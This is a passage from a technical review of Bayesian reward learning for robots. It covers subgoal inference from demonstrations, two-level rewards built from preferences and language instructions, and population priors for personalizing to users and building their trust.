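The algorithm was then given the first part of a game and had to distinguish the player's real target from a random page that was equally far away. Adding options raised its average accuracy from 62% to 66%. Guessing would score 50%, so the margin over chance grew by a third. The improvement was modest, and an earlier system with hand-designed features, many of them based on the text of the articles, still did better. The task was also easier than learning a full reward function because only the target page was unknown, and Cundy and Filan left out games in which the player had used the back button.

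### Letting the data decide how many subgoals there are

Cundy and Filan could list candidate subtasks from the taxi driver's possible routines and the popular Wikipedia pages. In a kitchen or a workshop, the robot may have to find the subtasks from the demonstrations, without knowing how many there are. Michini and How proposed Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning for this in 2012. "Nonparametric" means that the number of subgoals has no fixed limit. As Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, the method assumes that the person has one subgoal in mind at each step and chooses an action that leads towards it. Each subgoal has a reward function that is positive in one state and zero everywhere else. The method represents complicated behaviour as a series of many such subgoals.

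The robot has to work out which actions belong to which subgoal. Michini and How used a Dirichlet process prior, which statisticians often describe as a Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter one by one, and each either joins an occupied table, with a preference for crowded ones, or starts a new table. Here the customers are observed actions and the tables are subgoals. If the robot has already assigned N actions, nⱼ of them to subgoal j, then for the next action

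P(subgoal j) = nⱼ / (N + α)

P(new subgoal) = α / (N + α)

The concentration parameter α sets how readily the robot introduces new subgoals. With α = 1 and nine earlier actions, six aimed at the sink and three at the cupboard, the next action has a prior probability of 0.6 for the sink, 0.3 for the cupboard and 0.1 for a new subgoal. The probability of a new subgoal falls to 0.01 after 99 earlier actions and continues to fall as data accumulate, but never reaches zero. Under this prior, the expected number of subgoals is about 5.2 for 100 actions and 7.5 for 1,000.

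The robot then updates these probabilities using the Boltzmann likelihood of the action. Suppose the person can move in four directions and takes a step that has probability 0.02 if they are heading for the sink and 0.05 if they are heading for the cupboard. A new subgoal could be anywhere, so the step has a probability of about 0.25 under that explanation. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.012, 0.015 and 0.025. A new subgoal is now the most probable explanation, having risen from 10% to 48%. In practice, the robot goes through all the actions many times, reassigning each one in light of the others and moving the subgoals to fit. This procedure, called Gibbs sampling, is another form of MCMC.

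The likelihood requires Q-values for every possible subgoal, which is impractical when there are many states. *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (Maske, Kieson and colleagues, 2016) describes how Michini and How avoid this. A simple controller computes how it would steer towards a candidate subgoal, and the algorithm checks how closely the person's action resembles the controller's. This made the method usable on a quadrotor, though only for a basic flight through four waypoints.

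Maske and colleagues simplified the calculation further by grouping nearby states and starting a new group whenever a state was too far from all existing ones. This produces a single set of subgoals without probabilities. They used this method to teach people instead of robots. A scaled-down excavator learned subgoals from expert operators and used them to instruct novices loading a truck. Maske and colleagues report significant improvements in the novices' speed, safety and retention in an experiment with 113 people. The subgoals were evidently useful for instruction, but the experiment does not show whether the experts had them in mind.

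### Do people infer subgoals this way?

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, compared a related model with human judgement. They used a grid warehouse where workers collect items and deliver them to one of three destinations. Each job has one or more item lists, and the scheduler picks one list for each delivery. Workers may also pick up extra items if this adds no steps, so their paths often include items that were not on the list.

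Their model applies the Dirichlet process to whole paths, whereas Michini and How applied it to single actions. Each path either follows a list that the model has already inferred from other paths or needs a new one:

P(path i follows list k) ∝ nₖ / (N − 1 + α) · P(path i | list k)

P(path i needs a new list) ∝ α / (N − 1 + α) · average of P(path i | list) over all possible lists

N is the number of paths and nₖ is the number of other paths that follow list k. Nakahashi and colleagues set α to 0.015. With eight paths, the prior probability that a given path follows a new list is 0.015 / 7.015, or about 0.2%, so the model adds a list only when the existing ones explain a path very badly.

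In the experiment, 29 people each studied 22 jobs. For each job, they saw eight paths and judged how many item lists there were and what was on them. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.973 with the share of people who chose each list. A version that analysed each path separately reached 0.644, and two simpler rules reached 0.495 and 0.267. The version that analysed paths separately used the same prior over lists and the same likelihood as the full model, so the full model's gain over it came from pooling the evidence across paths.

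Two of the jobs show why pooling matters. In one, every path made a detour to pass item 5, though each also passed other items. People and the model concluded that only item 5 was on the list, while the alternative models added lists that weren't needed to explain the paths. In the other job, no path contained a detour, but people still identified two lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3, because those items appeared too regularly to be a coincidence.

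A correlation of 0.973 means that the model's judgments of these paths closely match people's. It doesn't establish that the model finds the true reasons behind everyday behaviour, since the participants had learned the rules of an artificial warehouse and every path obeyed them. Nakahashi and colleagues call their scenarios extremely simplistic. They also point out that the model predicts a worker's choice of list from how often each list has appeared, whereas people would also consider which list is efficient.

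They then tested in simulation whether the inferred lists would help an assistant. The assistant watched the beginning of a worker's path, guessed one of the items the worker needed and fetched it. An assistant that had learned the lists with the Bayesian model from only a few earlier paths did almost as well as one given the true lists. Assistants using the other models scored lower and varied more from run to run. The worker was a program that always took the best route for its list, so the simulation included none of the habits that concern Cundy and Filan.

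### A requirement of the task or a habit of the person

Nakahashi and colleagues treat a detour as strong evidence for a subgoal. If a worker walks out of the way to pass item 5, then item 5 is probably on the list. Cundy and Filan would explain a similar detour by a routine that happens to pass item 5. Cundy and Filan note that Nakahashi and colleagues assume that the task is inherently hierarchical, whereas in their own model, the person imposes the hierarchy as a shortcut for planning.

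A robot should copy a step that the task requires, but it need not copy a habit. A person who always rinses the plates before loading the dishwasher may have a machine that needs this, or may have picked up the habit with an older machine. In the first case, the robot should rinse the plates too, even after someone has rearranged the kitchen. In the second, it can skip the rinsing and leave the person just as satisfied. In Bayesian terms, a requirement of the task belongs in the reward function, and a habit belongs in the likelihood. The robot will reproduce a habit if the designer puts it in the reward function, and will leave out a necessary step if the designer treats that step as a habit.

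A single path cannot show whether a person made a detour because the stop was on their list or because it was part of a routine. In Nakahashi and colleagues' model, a path that misses an item on the list has probability zero under that list, so the person should make a required stop however far away it is. In Cundy and Filan's model, a person is less likely to choose a routine as its route gets worse relative to the alternatives. A robot could therefore learn a lot from demonstrations in which the usual detour has become much longer. Neither paper's experiments test one explanation against the other, because Cundy and Filan's simulated driver was built to have routines and the warehouse workers had lists.

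### Subgoals tied to places and times

Michini and How's prior depends on how many actions belong to each subgoal, but not on where or when they happened. Šošić and colleagues show that this causes problems when the robot has to act for itself. In a state the person never visited, the prior gives the same subgoal probabilities as everywhere else. If 60% of the observed actions were aimed at the sink, the robot will give the sink a probability of 0.6 even when it is standing beside the cupboard. The prior also makes it hard to tell a slip from a change of plan, because it does not account for whether the actions just before and after had the same aim.

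Šošić and colleagues replace it with a prior that links every state to another state or to itself, with links between nearby states more probable. They measure distance by the expected number of steps from one state to the other, so two places on opposite sides of a wall count as far apart. States joined by a chain of links share a subgoal, so a robot in an unfamiliar state can now take its subgoal from the region around it.

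This spatial version suits people whose aims stay the same, because each place has a single subgoal. A person whose aims change during the task may pass the same place twice while pursuing different subgoals. For such tasks, Šošić and colleagues offer a temporal version that links actions instead of states. It favours links between actions close in time, on the assumption that people pursue one subgoal for a while before turning to the next.

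They also found a fault in the Boltzmann likelihood when the robot uses it to locate subgoals. A subgoal in a corner of a grid produces high Q-values simply because an agent that reaches the corner has trouble leaving it and collects the reward again and again. When the demonstrator walked straight up the middle of the grid, the old likelihood gave implausibly high probabilities to the top corners. Šošić and colleagues therefore rescale the Q-values in each state:

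Q′(s, a) = (Q\*(s, a) − lowest Q\*) / (highest Q\* − lowest Q\*)

In every state, the worst action now scores 0 and the best scores 1. This reduces the pull of the corners and makes β easier to set. With β = 2.3, for example, the person is ten times as likely to take the best action as the worst, whatever the task or the size of the reward.

In tests on randomly generated worlds with 100 states, the simulated expert chose a wrong action 10% of the time. When only a few states carried rewards, the subgoal methods needed less data than standard approaches. When many states carried rewards, Michini and How's method did much worse, but the spatial version still outperformed all the methods it was compared with. This result is encouraging because the behaviour in those worlds did not really consist of a few subgoals. Adding spatial information after inferring the subgoals helped less than using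 it during inference.

Šošić and colleagues also guided a KUKA robot arm by hand through eight movement tasks and marked the true subgoals themselves. The temporal version located these subgoals with, on average, over 70% less error than Michini and How's method. In most tasks, its typical error was about the width of one grid cell, or 1 cm. Both methods had large errors near transitions between subgoals, where the marking was somewhat subjective.

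Because the model is Bayesian, the robot can also estimate where its predictions are unreliable. In a task where the arm moved round a cycle of target positions, uncertainty was high in the middle of the cycle, where there were no demonstrations. Šošić and colleagues showed in simulation that the robot learned faster when it asked for demonstrations in such places than when it asked in random ones. Their models require a finite list of states and actions, which is a serious restriction for an arm that moves continuously.

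### Using subtasks to recover from errors

A robot that has divided a task into parts can work out which part has gone wrong. Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, build on Michini and How's approach for tasks in which the robot must press, push or grip. They define a skill by its subgoal and the forces, distances and gripper positions that are normal while it runs. Here too, a Dirichlet process means that the number of skills doesn't have to be set in advance.

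Willibald and Lee also judge the demonstrator's progress differently. Michini and How's likelihood asks only whether the next action is a good start towards a candidate subgoal. In a simulated demonstration, a robot pushed a box off a table, continued to a turning point and then came back. Most of its actions on the way out were reasonable first steps towards the final position, so the older method put them all into one skill. Willibald and Lee instead compare the whole demonstrated route to a candidate subgoal with the best possible route:

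ε = value of the demonstrated route / value of the best route

With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a demonstrator who takes eight steps when five would be enough scores 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A demonstrator who detours around an obstacle scores 1 if no shorter path exists.

In the box-pushing task, Willibald and Lee's method assigned 89.3% of the moments to the right skill, compared with 41.8% for the method based on subgoals alone and 79.5% for one that used only forces and distances. Its lead over the force-and-distance method was small when they scored whole segments instead of single moments. Averaged over all the measures, these two methods scored 79.2 and 77.3. The figures come from a single short task, so they support combining subgoals and forces but give little indication of how large the advantage would be in other tasks.

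The robot arranges the skills in a task graph, which records which skills should follow which. It starts the next skill only after reaching the current subgoal, so every inferred subgoal becomes a requirement of the task. If the demonstrator paused somewhere out of habit and the algorithm mistook that place for a subgoal, the robot has to go there too.

During each skill, the robot checks whether its position is familiar enough for a meaningful comparison of its speed and the forces on its hand with those in the demonstrations. If the position is unfamiliar, the robot continues under supervision and collects more data. If the position is familiar but the measurements are outside the range seen in training, the robot stops and looks for a recovery it has already learned for this kind of failure. If it finds none, it asks the user to demonstrate one and attaches the new skills where the failure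 occurred in the graph.

Willibald and Lee tried this on a real robot arm that had to place one object on top of another. When the object slipped from the gripper while the robot was carrying it, the force on the hand dropped suddenly, and the robot stopped after 300 milliseconds of abnormal readings. The user then showed it how to pick the object up again. Because the recovery belongs to the carrying skill as a whole, the robot can use it wherever the object falls along the way. A person still has to demonstrate the first recovery from each new kind of failure.

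## Feedback about which subtask to do and how to do it

A demonstration of a job with several subtasks shows both the order in which the person does them and how they do each one. When the person instead chooses between two of the robot's runs or presses the stop button, they may be reacting to the order of the subtasks or to how the robot did them.

### A reward with two parts

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, define a separate reward for each kind of preference. The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) scores the decision to start subtask o in state s after subtask o⁻. The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) scores action a in state s while the robot is working on o. Qian and colleagues train each level of the robot's policy on its own reward. To apply the Boltzmann rule to whole behaviours, a Bayesian robot needs a single score, and the simplest one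 is the sum:

R(ξ) = Σ r_H(o⁻, s, o) + Σ r_L(s, o, a)

The first sum has one term for each subtask the robot starts, and the second has one term for each step.

A flat reward r(s, a) cannot express every preference of this kind. In one of Qian and colleagues' tests, a rescue robot should deliver all the supplies of one type before switching to the other. The state doesn't record what the robot delivered last, so a flat reward cannot distinguish continuing with one type from switching. In another test, the robot should keep away from a stool, but only when it is fetching or delivering an egg. An empty-handed robot near the stool may be on its way to an egg or to an apple, and a flat reward gives both cases the same reward. A flat reward could express both preferences if a designer added the previous and current subtasks to the state. The two-level form includes this information from the start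 and keeps its two parts separate, which matters when the robot receives feedback.

Suppose a kitchen robot doesn't know whether a person wants the glasses or the pans washed first, or whether they want the plates stacked gently or quickly. Each option has probability 0.5. The reward is 1 higher for each preference the robot gets right, and β = 1. The robot shows two runs, and the person picks the one with the glasses first, the gentle stacking, or both.

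| How the two runs differ | Probability of "glasses first" | Probability of "stack gently" |
|---|---|---|
| Only in stacking | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Only in order | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| In both | 0.690 | 0.690 |

When both runs do the subtasks in the same order, r_H adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so the answer updates only the low-level reward. When the runs differ in both the order of the subtasks and how they are done, the answer updates both rewards, but each by less than if the runs differed in only one of these ways.

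The mixed answer also makes the robot's beliefs about order and manner depend on each other. If the robot later learns that the person wants the pans first, the order can't have been the reason for the earlier choice, and the probability of "stack gently" rises from 0.690 to 0.807. If the person wants the glasses first, that explains part of the choice, and the probability falls to 0.638. A robot that stored separate probabilities for order and manner couldn't make these updates.

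### A stop with two explanations

The robot can design comparisons in which only the choice of subtask or only the way of doing it varies, but it cannot control which of these prompts a person to interrupt. The stop likelihood in MAVRL adds up the robot's recent mistakes without distinguishing a badly chosen subtask from a badly performed one. A two-level robot has to distinguish them because they need different corrections. If it was doing the wrong subtask and responds by doing it more gently, the person will have to stop it again.

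The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. A robot is loading pans into the dishwasher at speed when the person presses stop. It considers two explanations, "wrong subtask" and "wrong manner", each with probability 0.5. This person often lets a harmless mistake in the order pass, so a stop has probability 0.3 if the subtask is wrong. They are less patient with rough handling, so a stop has probability 0.6 if the manner is wrong. Bayes' rule gives

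P(wrong manner | stop) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.667

The robot now shows two ways of loading the same pans, one gentle and one quick, and the person chooses the gentle one. If the manner was the problem, this answer has probability 0.9. If the subtask was the problem, the person has no particular view about the loading, and the answer has probability 0.5. The update is

P(wrong manner | stop, gentle) = (0.9 × 0.667) / (0.9 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.333) = 0.783

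Had the person chosen the quick version, the probability would have dropped to 0.286.

A better question would ask the person to choose between continuing with the pans gently and switching to the glasses at the same speed. If the person picks the right remedy with probability 0.9 under either explanation, choosing the gentle pans raises the probability of "wrong manner" from 0.667 to 0.947. The first question was weaker because one of the explanations gave no reason to expect one answer over another. Both calculations omit the possibility that the subtask and the manner were both wrong, which a real system would have to include.

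The robot can avoid some of this guesswork by letting people name what they are judging. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to compare pairs of robot videos on criteria they chose themselves, such as speed, smoothness or completion of a subtask. In a task where a robot moved toast to a plate, one run might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. An annotator will struggle to say which run is better overall, but can prefer each run on a different named criterion.

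For the toast task, the annotators made 1,477 such judgements on 295 pairs, using 41 labels. Each judgement took about half as long as an overall comparison, because an annotator who had watched two videos could judge them on several criteria. One neural network learns from all the judgements and takes the name of the criterion as an input. The robot's policy is then optimised for a high score on each criterion.

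On four tasks with a real arm, this approach beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points on average. In a simulated test of moving objects into containers, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a method using overall preferences, but the margins of error were larger than the gap. Torne and colleagues' network gives one fitted score for each criterion instead of a posterior, and they do not build a two-level reward. They address the attribution problem by asking the person to say what the judgement is about, so the robot doesn't have to infer it.

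### Choosing a grasp and carrying it out

In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (submitted to a 2018 robotics conference), Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues let the robot learn at both levels without assigning feedback to either. The upper level chooses a type of grasp (pinch, power or medium wrap) and a place on the object. The lower level chooses ten numbers that describe the palm's position before and during the grasp, and its orientation.

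Someone watching a grasp judges what happened to the object, not those ten numbers. Pinsler and colleagues therefore learn a first reward model from comparisons of outcomes. Its three inputs are how far the object moved sideways, how far it moved vertically and how much it turned. The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. It gives an expected reward and a standard deviation for any outcome. The comparisons make the exact posterior intractable, so they approximate it with Laplace's method.

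The robot also needs to predict how good a motion will be before trying it. For each grasp type, a second Gaussian process predicts the reward from the place on the object and the planned motion, using the first model's estimates as training data. Both levels use this second model. The lower level shifts towards motions with a higher reward, while the upper level picks the type and place with the highest value of

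expected reward + c × standard deviation

where c sets how strongly the robot favours grasps it is unsure about.

A single comparison can change both the choice of grasp and the motion. If one pinch grasp goes badly but similar pinches go well, the model lowers its prediction mainly for motions like the bad one. If every pinch goes badly at that place, the expected reward for pinching there falls, and the upper level tries something else. This works as long as the person cares only about outcomes. Someone who dislikes pinch grasps regardless of the outcome could not teach the robot this preference, because none of the three measurements records the grasp type.

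To save effort, the robot asks for a comparison only when it expects the answer to change the posterior by more than a set threshold. Pinsler and colleagues measured the saving on a simpler simulated task in which a robot throws a ball at a target from the left or right side of a hilly landscape. Over 200 throws, the robot asked about 60 questions at the lowest threshold and about 10 at the highest. With about 10 questions, it learned to choose the correct side faster than with about 60, but its throws were less precise, so its average reward settled at 1.85 instead of about 2.05.

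In a further test, the robot that learned from outcomes chose the correct side 97% of the time after 500 throws. A version that learned directly from the throwing parameters, with no outcome model, chose correctly 75% of the time.

In all these tests, a program rather than a person gave the feedback, comparing outcomes using a hand-written reward with random noise. The grasping experiment used a simulated KUKA arm and hand, so Pinsler and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot. The success rate rose from 58% to 89% across 250 attempts. The upper level began close to its best performance because a geometric matching procedure already supplied suitable grasps. It got worse while the reward models were still poor, then recovered. The gain therefore came from better motions, and the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method learns to choose grasps without that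 procedure.

### From a written instruction to two rewards

Qian and colleagues use written instructions instead of comparisons. Their method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR), has a large language model write the two reward functions as short programs. The prompt describes the task, the available subtasks and actions, and the approximate size of the existing task reward. It also includes parts of the simulator's code and the person's instructions about behaviour.

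The instructions add to existing rewards. The low level still has a reward for completing the current subtask, and the high level still has the reward for the whole task. Without these rewards, a robot could obey "stay away from the stool" by never fetching an egg.

L2HR then works in two stages:

1. The language model writes several candidates for r_L. L2HR discards programs that fail to run or refer to variables that don't exist, and trains a low-level policy on each of the rest. It keeps the policies that still complete their subtasks.
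2. The language model writes candidates for r_H, and L2HR trains a high-level policy on each, using a low-level policy that survived the first stage. It returns the combinations that score above a threshold on the original task.

Qian and colleagues compared L2HR with two baselines. One used only the existing task rewards, without the instructions. The other trained both levels on a flat reward generated by GPT-4o, the same language model that L2HR uses. They tested the methods in three simulated settings. In Rescue World, the rules were to finish one type of supply first and to avoid danger zones while carrying supplies. In the household simulator iTHOR, the robot had to alternate between apples and eggs and avoid the stool on egg trips. In Kitchen, it had to chop vegetables in a preferred order, with the low-level skills fixed in advance.

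The table gives the share of trained policies that followed the instructions as well as possible while doing the task, as measured by hand-written rewards. For the two methods that use a language model, it includes only policies that completed the task.

| Setting | Task rewards only | Flat reward | L2HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

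A flat reward cannot express some of the instructions in the first two settings, so its failure there is unsurprising. Kitchen is more informative because a flat reward could have expressed the chopping order. However, the program had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the robot was chopping, and only one flat candidate got this right. With access to the subtasks, the language model could simply refer to "chop onion". The two-level reward therefore does better partly because it is easier to write correctly.

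In a separate evaluation, 30 people recruited online watched videos from Rescue World or Kitchen without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how well each robot followed written instructions, from 1 to 5. L2HR scored 4.76 for finishing one type of supply first, compared with 2.42 for the flat reward, and 4.47 for the chopping order, compared with 1.70. The two methods scored similarly on avoiding danger zones, as one would expect, since the state includes whether the robot is carrying something and a flat reward can depend on that. The researchers wrote the instructions, so the participants did not state their own preferences, and their ratings were not used to learn the rewards.

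L2HR also avoids the attribution problem, because its prompts contain separate high-level and low-level instructions, so someone has already decided which level each preference belongs to. The flat baseline received the same preferences in one combined description without the subtask information, which may explain some of the gap. L2HR outputs a set of reward programs that passed the tests, without probabilities. If a user later stops the robot, L2HR has no rule for deciding which of the two programs to revise. Qian and colleagues consider reward design most suitable where the specification is fairly stable and people use the robot repeatedly, and name real-world robotics as a next step.

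### Trees, rankings and subgoals

Researchers also use "hierarchy" for designs that do not separate the choice of a subtask from its execution. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) structure the reward function as a tree of yes-or-no tests on the state and action, such as "is the goal less than 1.16 away?". Each path through the tests ends in a leaf with its own reward. Each step of a behaviour earns the reward of the leaf it reaches, and the behaviour's score is the sum of these rewards.

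The algorithm estimates a total score for each behaviour from people's comparisons and divides it equally among the behaviour's steps. A leaf's reward is the average of these shares over all the steps that fall into it. The algorithm grows the tree by splitting leaves where this most reduces the error, then removes splits that add too little. Each leaf also has a variance, which measures how much the shares within it differ, and the algorithm uses this to choose the next behaviours to compare. The method therefore estimates its uncertainty, but it has no posterior because it doesn't derive the variance from a prior using Bayes' rule.

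Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people. The resulting rewards worked well for landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but not for a maze or for driving a car to a goal. The tree showed what had gone wrong with the car. It penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line, although the person only wanted the car to reach the goal. In the recorded runs, the car always started facing right, and most successful runs went straight ahead. Because the method shared credit equally among all steps, it learned this pattern as a preference about how to drive.

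In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024) use a hierarchy of priorities. A person ranks several measured signals by importance once, and their method, HERON, then generates all the comparisons automatically. For the office delivery robot, the ranking might put distance from people above speed. If one of two routes keeps further from people by more than a set margin, by default one standard deviation of that signal, HERON prefers it regardless of speed. Otherwise, HERON compares their speeds. It then trains a neural network on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which yields one fitted reward and no posterior.

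In HERON's labels, no gain on a lower-ranked signal can outweigh a clear loss on a higher-ranked one, whereas in the two-level sum, very good execution can make up for a poor choice of subtask. A designer could therefore use a ranking to give the choice of subtask strict priority over how it is done, but not to specify how much delay to accept for an extra half-metre of clearance.

Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON mainly on simulated traffic lights, ranking queue length first and waiting time second among six signals. HERON did better than weighted sums of the signals, including the one the researchers used to score the results. When they changed the cars' speed halfway through training, HERON still reached a high reward, while a weighted sum was sensitive to the change unless training used a much lower learning rate, which slowed learning. They attribute this to HERON using only the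 order of two values, so a signal that suddenly doubles in size doesn't gain weight. On four simulated robots whose signals had no obvious ranking, HERON matched or slightly exceeded hand-tuned weights.

*PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) divides the robot's policy into two levels. The upper level sets a subgoal every few steps, and the lower level tries to reach it. A known difficulty with this arrangement is that the upper level's stored experience goes out of date as the lower level improves, because the same subgoal then leads to different results. *PIPER* learns a reward for the upper level from preference comparisons, which no person supplies, and uses it to relabel the old experience.

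PIPER uses a program to compare sequences of subgoals, on the grounds that collecting enough human comparisons would be impractical. After each subgoal, the program checks where the lower level has taken the robot and subtracts a point if the robot is not at the final goal. The sequence with the higher total is labeled as preferred. Because most sequences never reach the goal, PIPER also relabels them as if the robot had been pursuing other goals. Another term discourages the upper level from choosing subgoals that the lower level cannot yet reach.

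Singh and colleagues report that PIPER achieved success rates above 50% in difficult robotic environments where most other methods made little progress. It fits a single reward network, again without a posterior. Its comparisons depend only on whether the robot reached the goal, so a person cannot use them to express preferences about the order of the subtasks or how the robot carries them out.

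## Starting from what other people preferred

In most of the methods described so far, the designer chooses the prior by hand. A hierarchical prior instead treats each person's weights as a sample from a population distribution, which the robot learns from the people it has already worked for.

### Two levels of uncertainty

Let θ stand for the parameters of the population distribution, such as the average weight people put on clearance and how much they differ around that average. Let wᵢ stand for the weights of person i. The model is

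θ ~ P(θ)

wᵢ ~ P(w | θ), for each person i

feedbackᵢ ~ P(feedback | wᵢ)

where ~ means "comes from the distribution". The last line can be any of the likelihoods from earlier sections. Bayes' rule then gives one posterior for the population and everybody in it:

P(θ, w₁, …, wₙ | all feedback) ∝ P(θ) · Π [P(wᵢ | θ) · P(feedbackᵢ | wᵢ)]

People are independent once θ is fixed, so anything the robot learns about one household from another passes through θ.

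*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) sets out this model for demonstrations, which may come from one expert pursuing several goals or from several experts who attempt the same task with different preferences. The top level also covers the rationality coefficient β, so the robot learns how reliable demonstrators tend to be as well as what they tend to want. A simpler approach, empirical Bayes, finds the best-fitting θ and treats it as certain. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead keep a distribution over θ, which matters most when the robot has met only a few people.

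They tested the model on randomly generated worlds, with one 50-step demonstration for each task from a program that chose its actions by the Boltzmann rule. With 20 tasks, even a flat model that assumed a single reward function for all of them found better policies than the demonstrator's, and the two-level model did better still. The two-level model's results improved as the number of tasks grew, while the flat model's slowly got worse. The rewards in these worlds came from a two-level distribution of the kind the algorithm assumes, so the test provides little evidence about how well it would work for populations with a different structure.

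### Typical and unusual users

An example with normal distributions shows how a learned prior affects individual users. Suppose a home robot hands people things, and one weight describes how much a person likes it to keep its distance. Someone who cannot reach far may want the robot close, which makes the weight negative. For simplicity, assume each piece of feedback is a noisy reading of the weight, with variance 4.

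Earlier users gave four readings each, and their averages have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25. Noise accounts for 4/4 = 1 of that variance. The remaining 0.25 is an estimate of how much people really differ, so the learned prior has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. For a prior with mean m and variance v, and n readings that average x, the posterior mean is

estimate = (m/v + n·x/4) / (1/v + n/4)

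A new user's four readings average 2. A vague prior with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an estimate of (0 + 2) / (1 + 1) = 1.0. The learned prior gives (6 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 1.6, which is a better guess if this user resembles the earlier ones. Statisticians call this pull towards the population mean shrinkage. The learned prior carries as much weight as 16 readings, so the robot behaves sensibly for a typical user almost at once.

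The same pull makes the estimate worse for a user whose four readings average −2. The vague prior gives an estimate of −1.0, but the learned prior gives (6 − 2) / 5 = +0.8, so the robot stays back from someone who wants it close. The estimate has the right sign only after more than 12 such readings. After four, the robot is also confidently wrong, giving a negative weight a probability of only about 4%.

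The shape of the prior causes the problem, because a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 makes a weight of −2 practically impossible, at seven standard deviations from the mean. The designer can instead use a mixture that gives the learned prior a probability of 95% and the vague prior 5%.

| Average of four readings | Vague prior | Learned prior | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
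| 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| −2 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −0.41 |

When the readings average −2, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the vague part from 0.05 to 0.67, and the estimate turns negative after four readings. Including the vague part makes the estimate barely less accurate for a typical user.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, also learn a mixture prior from earlier users, but for language-model tutors rather than robots. Students, all played by a language model, arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, they choose between answers in two of six teaching styles. The system starts with no preference data and learns the mixture from completed sessions. On three groups of students and topics not used in its design, it removed between 44% and 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random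 pairs, a little over half of what a linear rule achieved when fitted to each student in hindsight.

### Trust in a robot that adapts

Experiments with people suggest that learning each person's preferences can add little when the robot starts from a good population prior. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023), 54 students searched a simulated town for gunmen, visiting 40 sites in each mission. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat. A software agent then recommended either sending in an armoured robot or entering without it. Using the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. The agent had to learn one weight, the importance of health relative to time.

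The agent learned this weight from whether the participant followed its advice. If t is the person's trust, between 0 and 1, and q is the Boltzmann probability that they would choose the recommended action for their own reasons, then

P(follows the advice) = t + (1 − t)·q

With t = 0.8, a person follows the advice with probability 0.98 if their own preferences favour it (q = 0.9) and 0.82 if their preferences oppose it (q = 0.1). Compliance from a trusting person is therefore weak evidence about their reward function. A refusal has probability 0.02 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so it shifts the odds towards the second by a factor of nine.

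Each participant completed one mission with each of three agents. The "fixed" agent assumed the person shared its weights. The "predicting" agent learned the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still optimised its own reward function. The "adaptive" agent adopted the learned weights as its own.

Learning began from a population prior for 30 participants and from a uniform prior for the other 24. Bhat, Shi and colleagues had made the population prior by running the algorithm on data from an earlier experiment and averaging the results, and it leaned towards protecting health. The performance score combines remaining health and time according to each participant's stated priorities.

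| Prior | Agent | Average trust (0 to 1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Fixed | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Population | Predicting | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Population | Adaptive | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Fixed | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Uniform | Predicting | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Uniform | Adaptive | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, participants trusted the adaptive agent significantly more than the other two and followed its advice more often. They also felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better, although measured performance did not differ significantly. With the population prior, the agents did not differ significantly in trust, advice followed or performance, but participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive agent than on the fixed one (3.70 versus 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat, Shi and colleagues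 suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive agent less predictable.

The fixed agent in the population-prior experiment earned more trust than the adaptive agent that started from a uniform prior. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the researchers' explanation that an accurate prior leaves little to adapt to. All the participants were students at one university, and the data used to build the prior came from the same population. The experiments therefore did not test the prior on someone it fits poorly, like the user in the example who wants the robot close.

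Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, had already found that 12 engineering students trusted the adaptive agent most, again with a uniform prior. The agents that did not adapt took their fixed weights from the same prior, so they weighted health and time equally. Part of the adaptive agent's advantage may therefore reflect a poor choice of fixed weights. They were still collecting data at the time, so the 12 students may be among the later 24 participants and should not count as separate confirmation.

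### Inferring a hidden user variable

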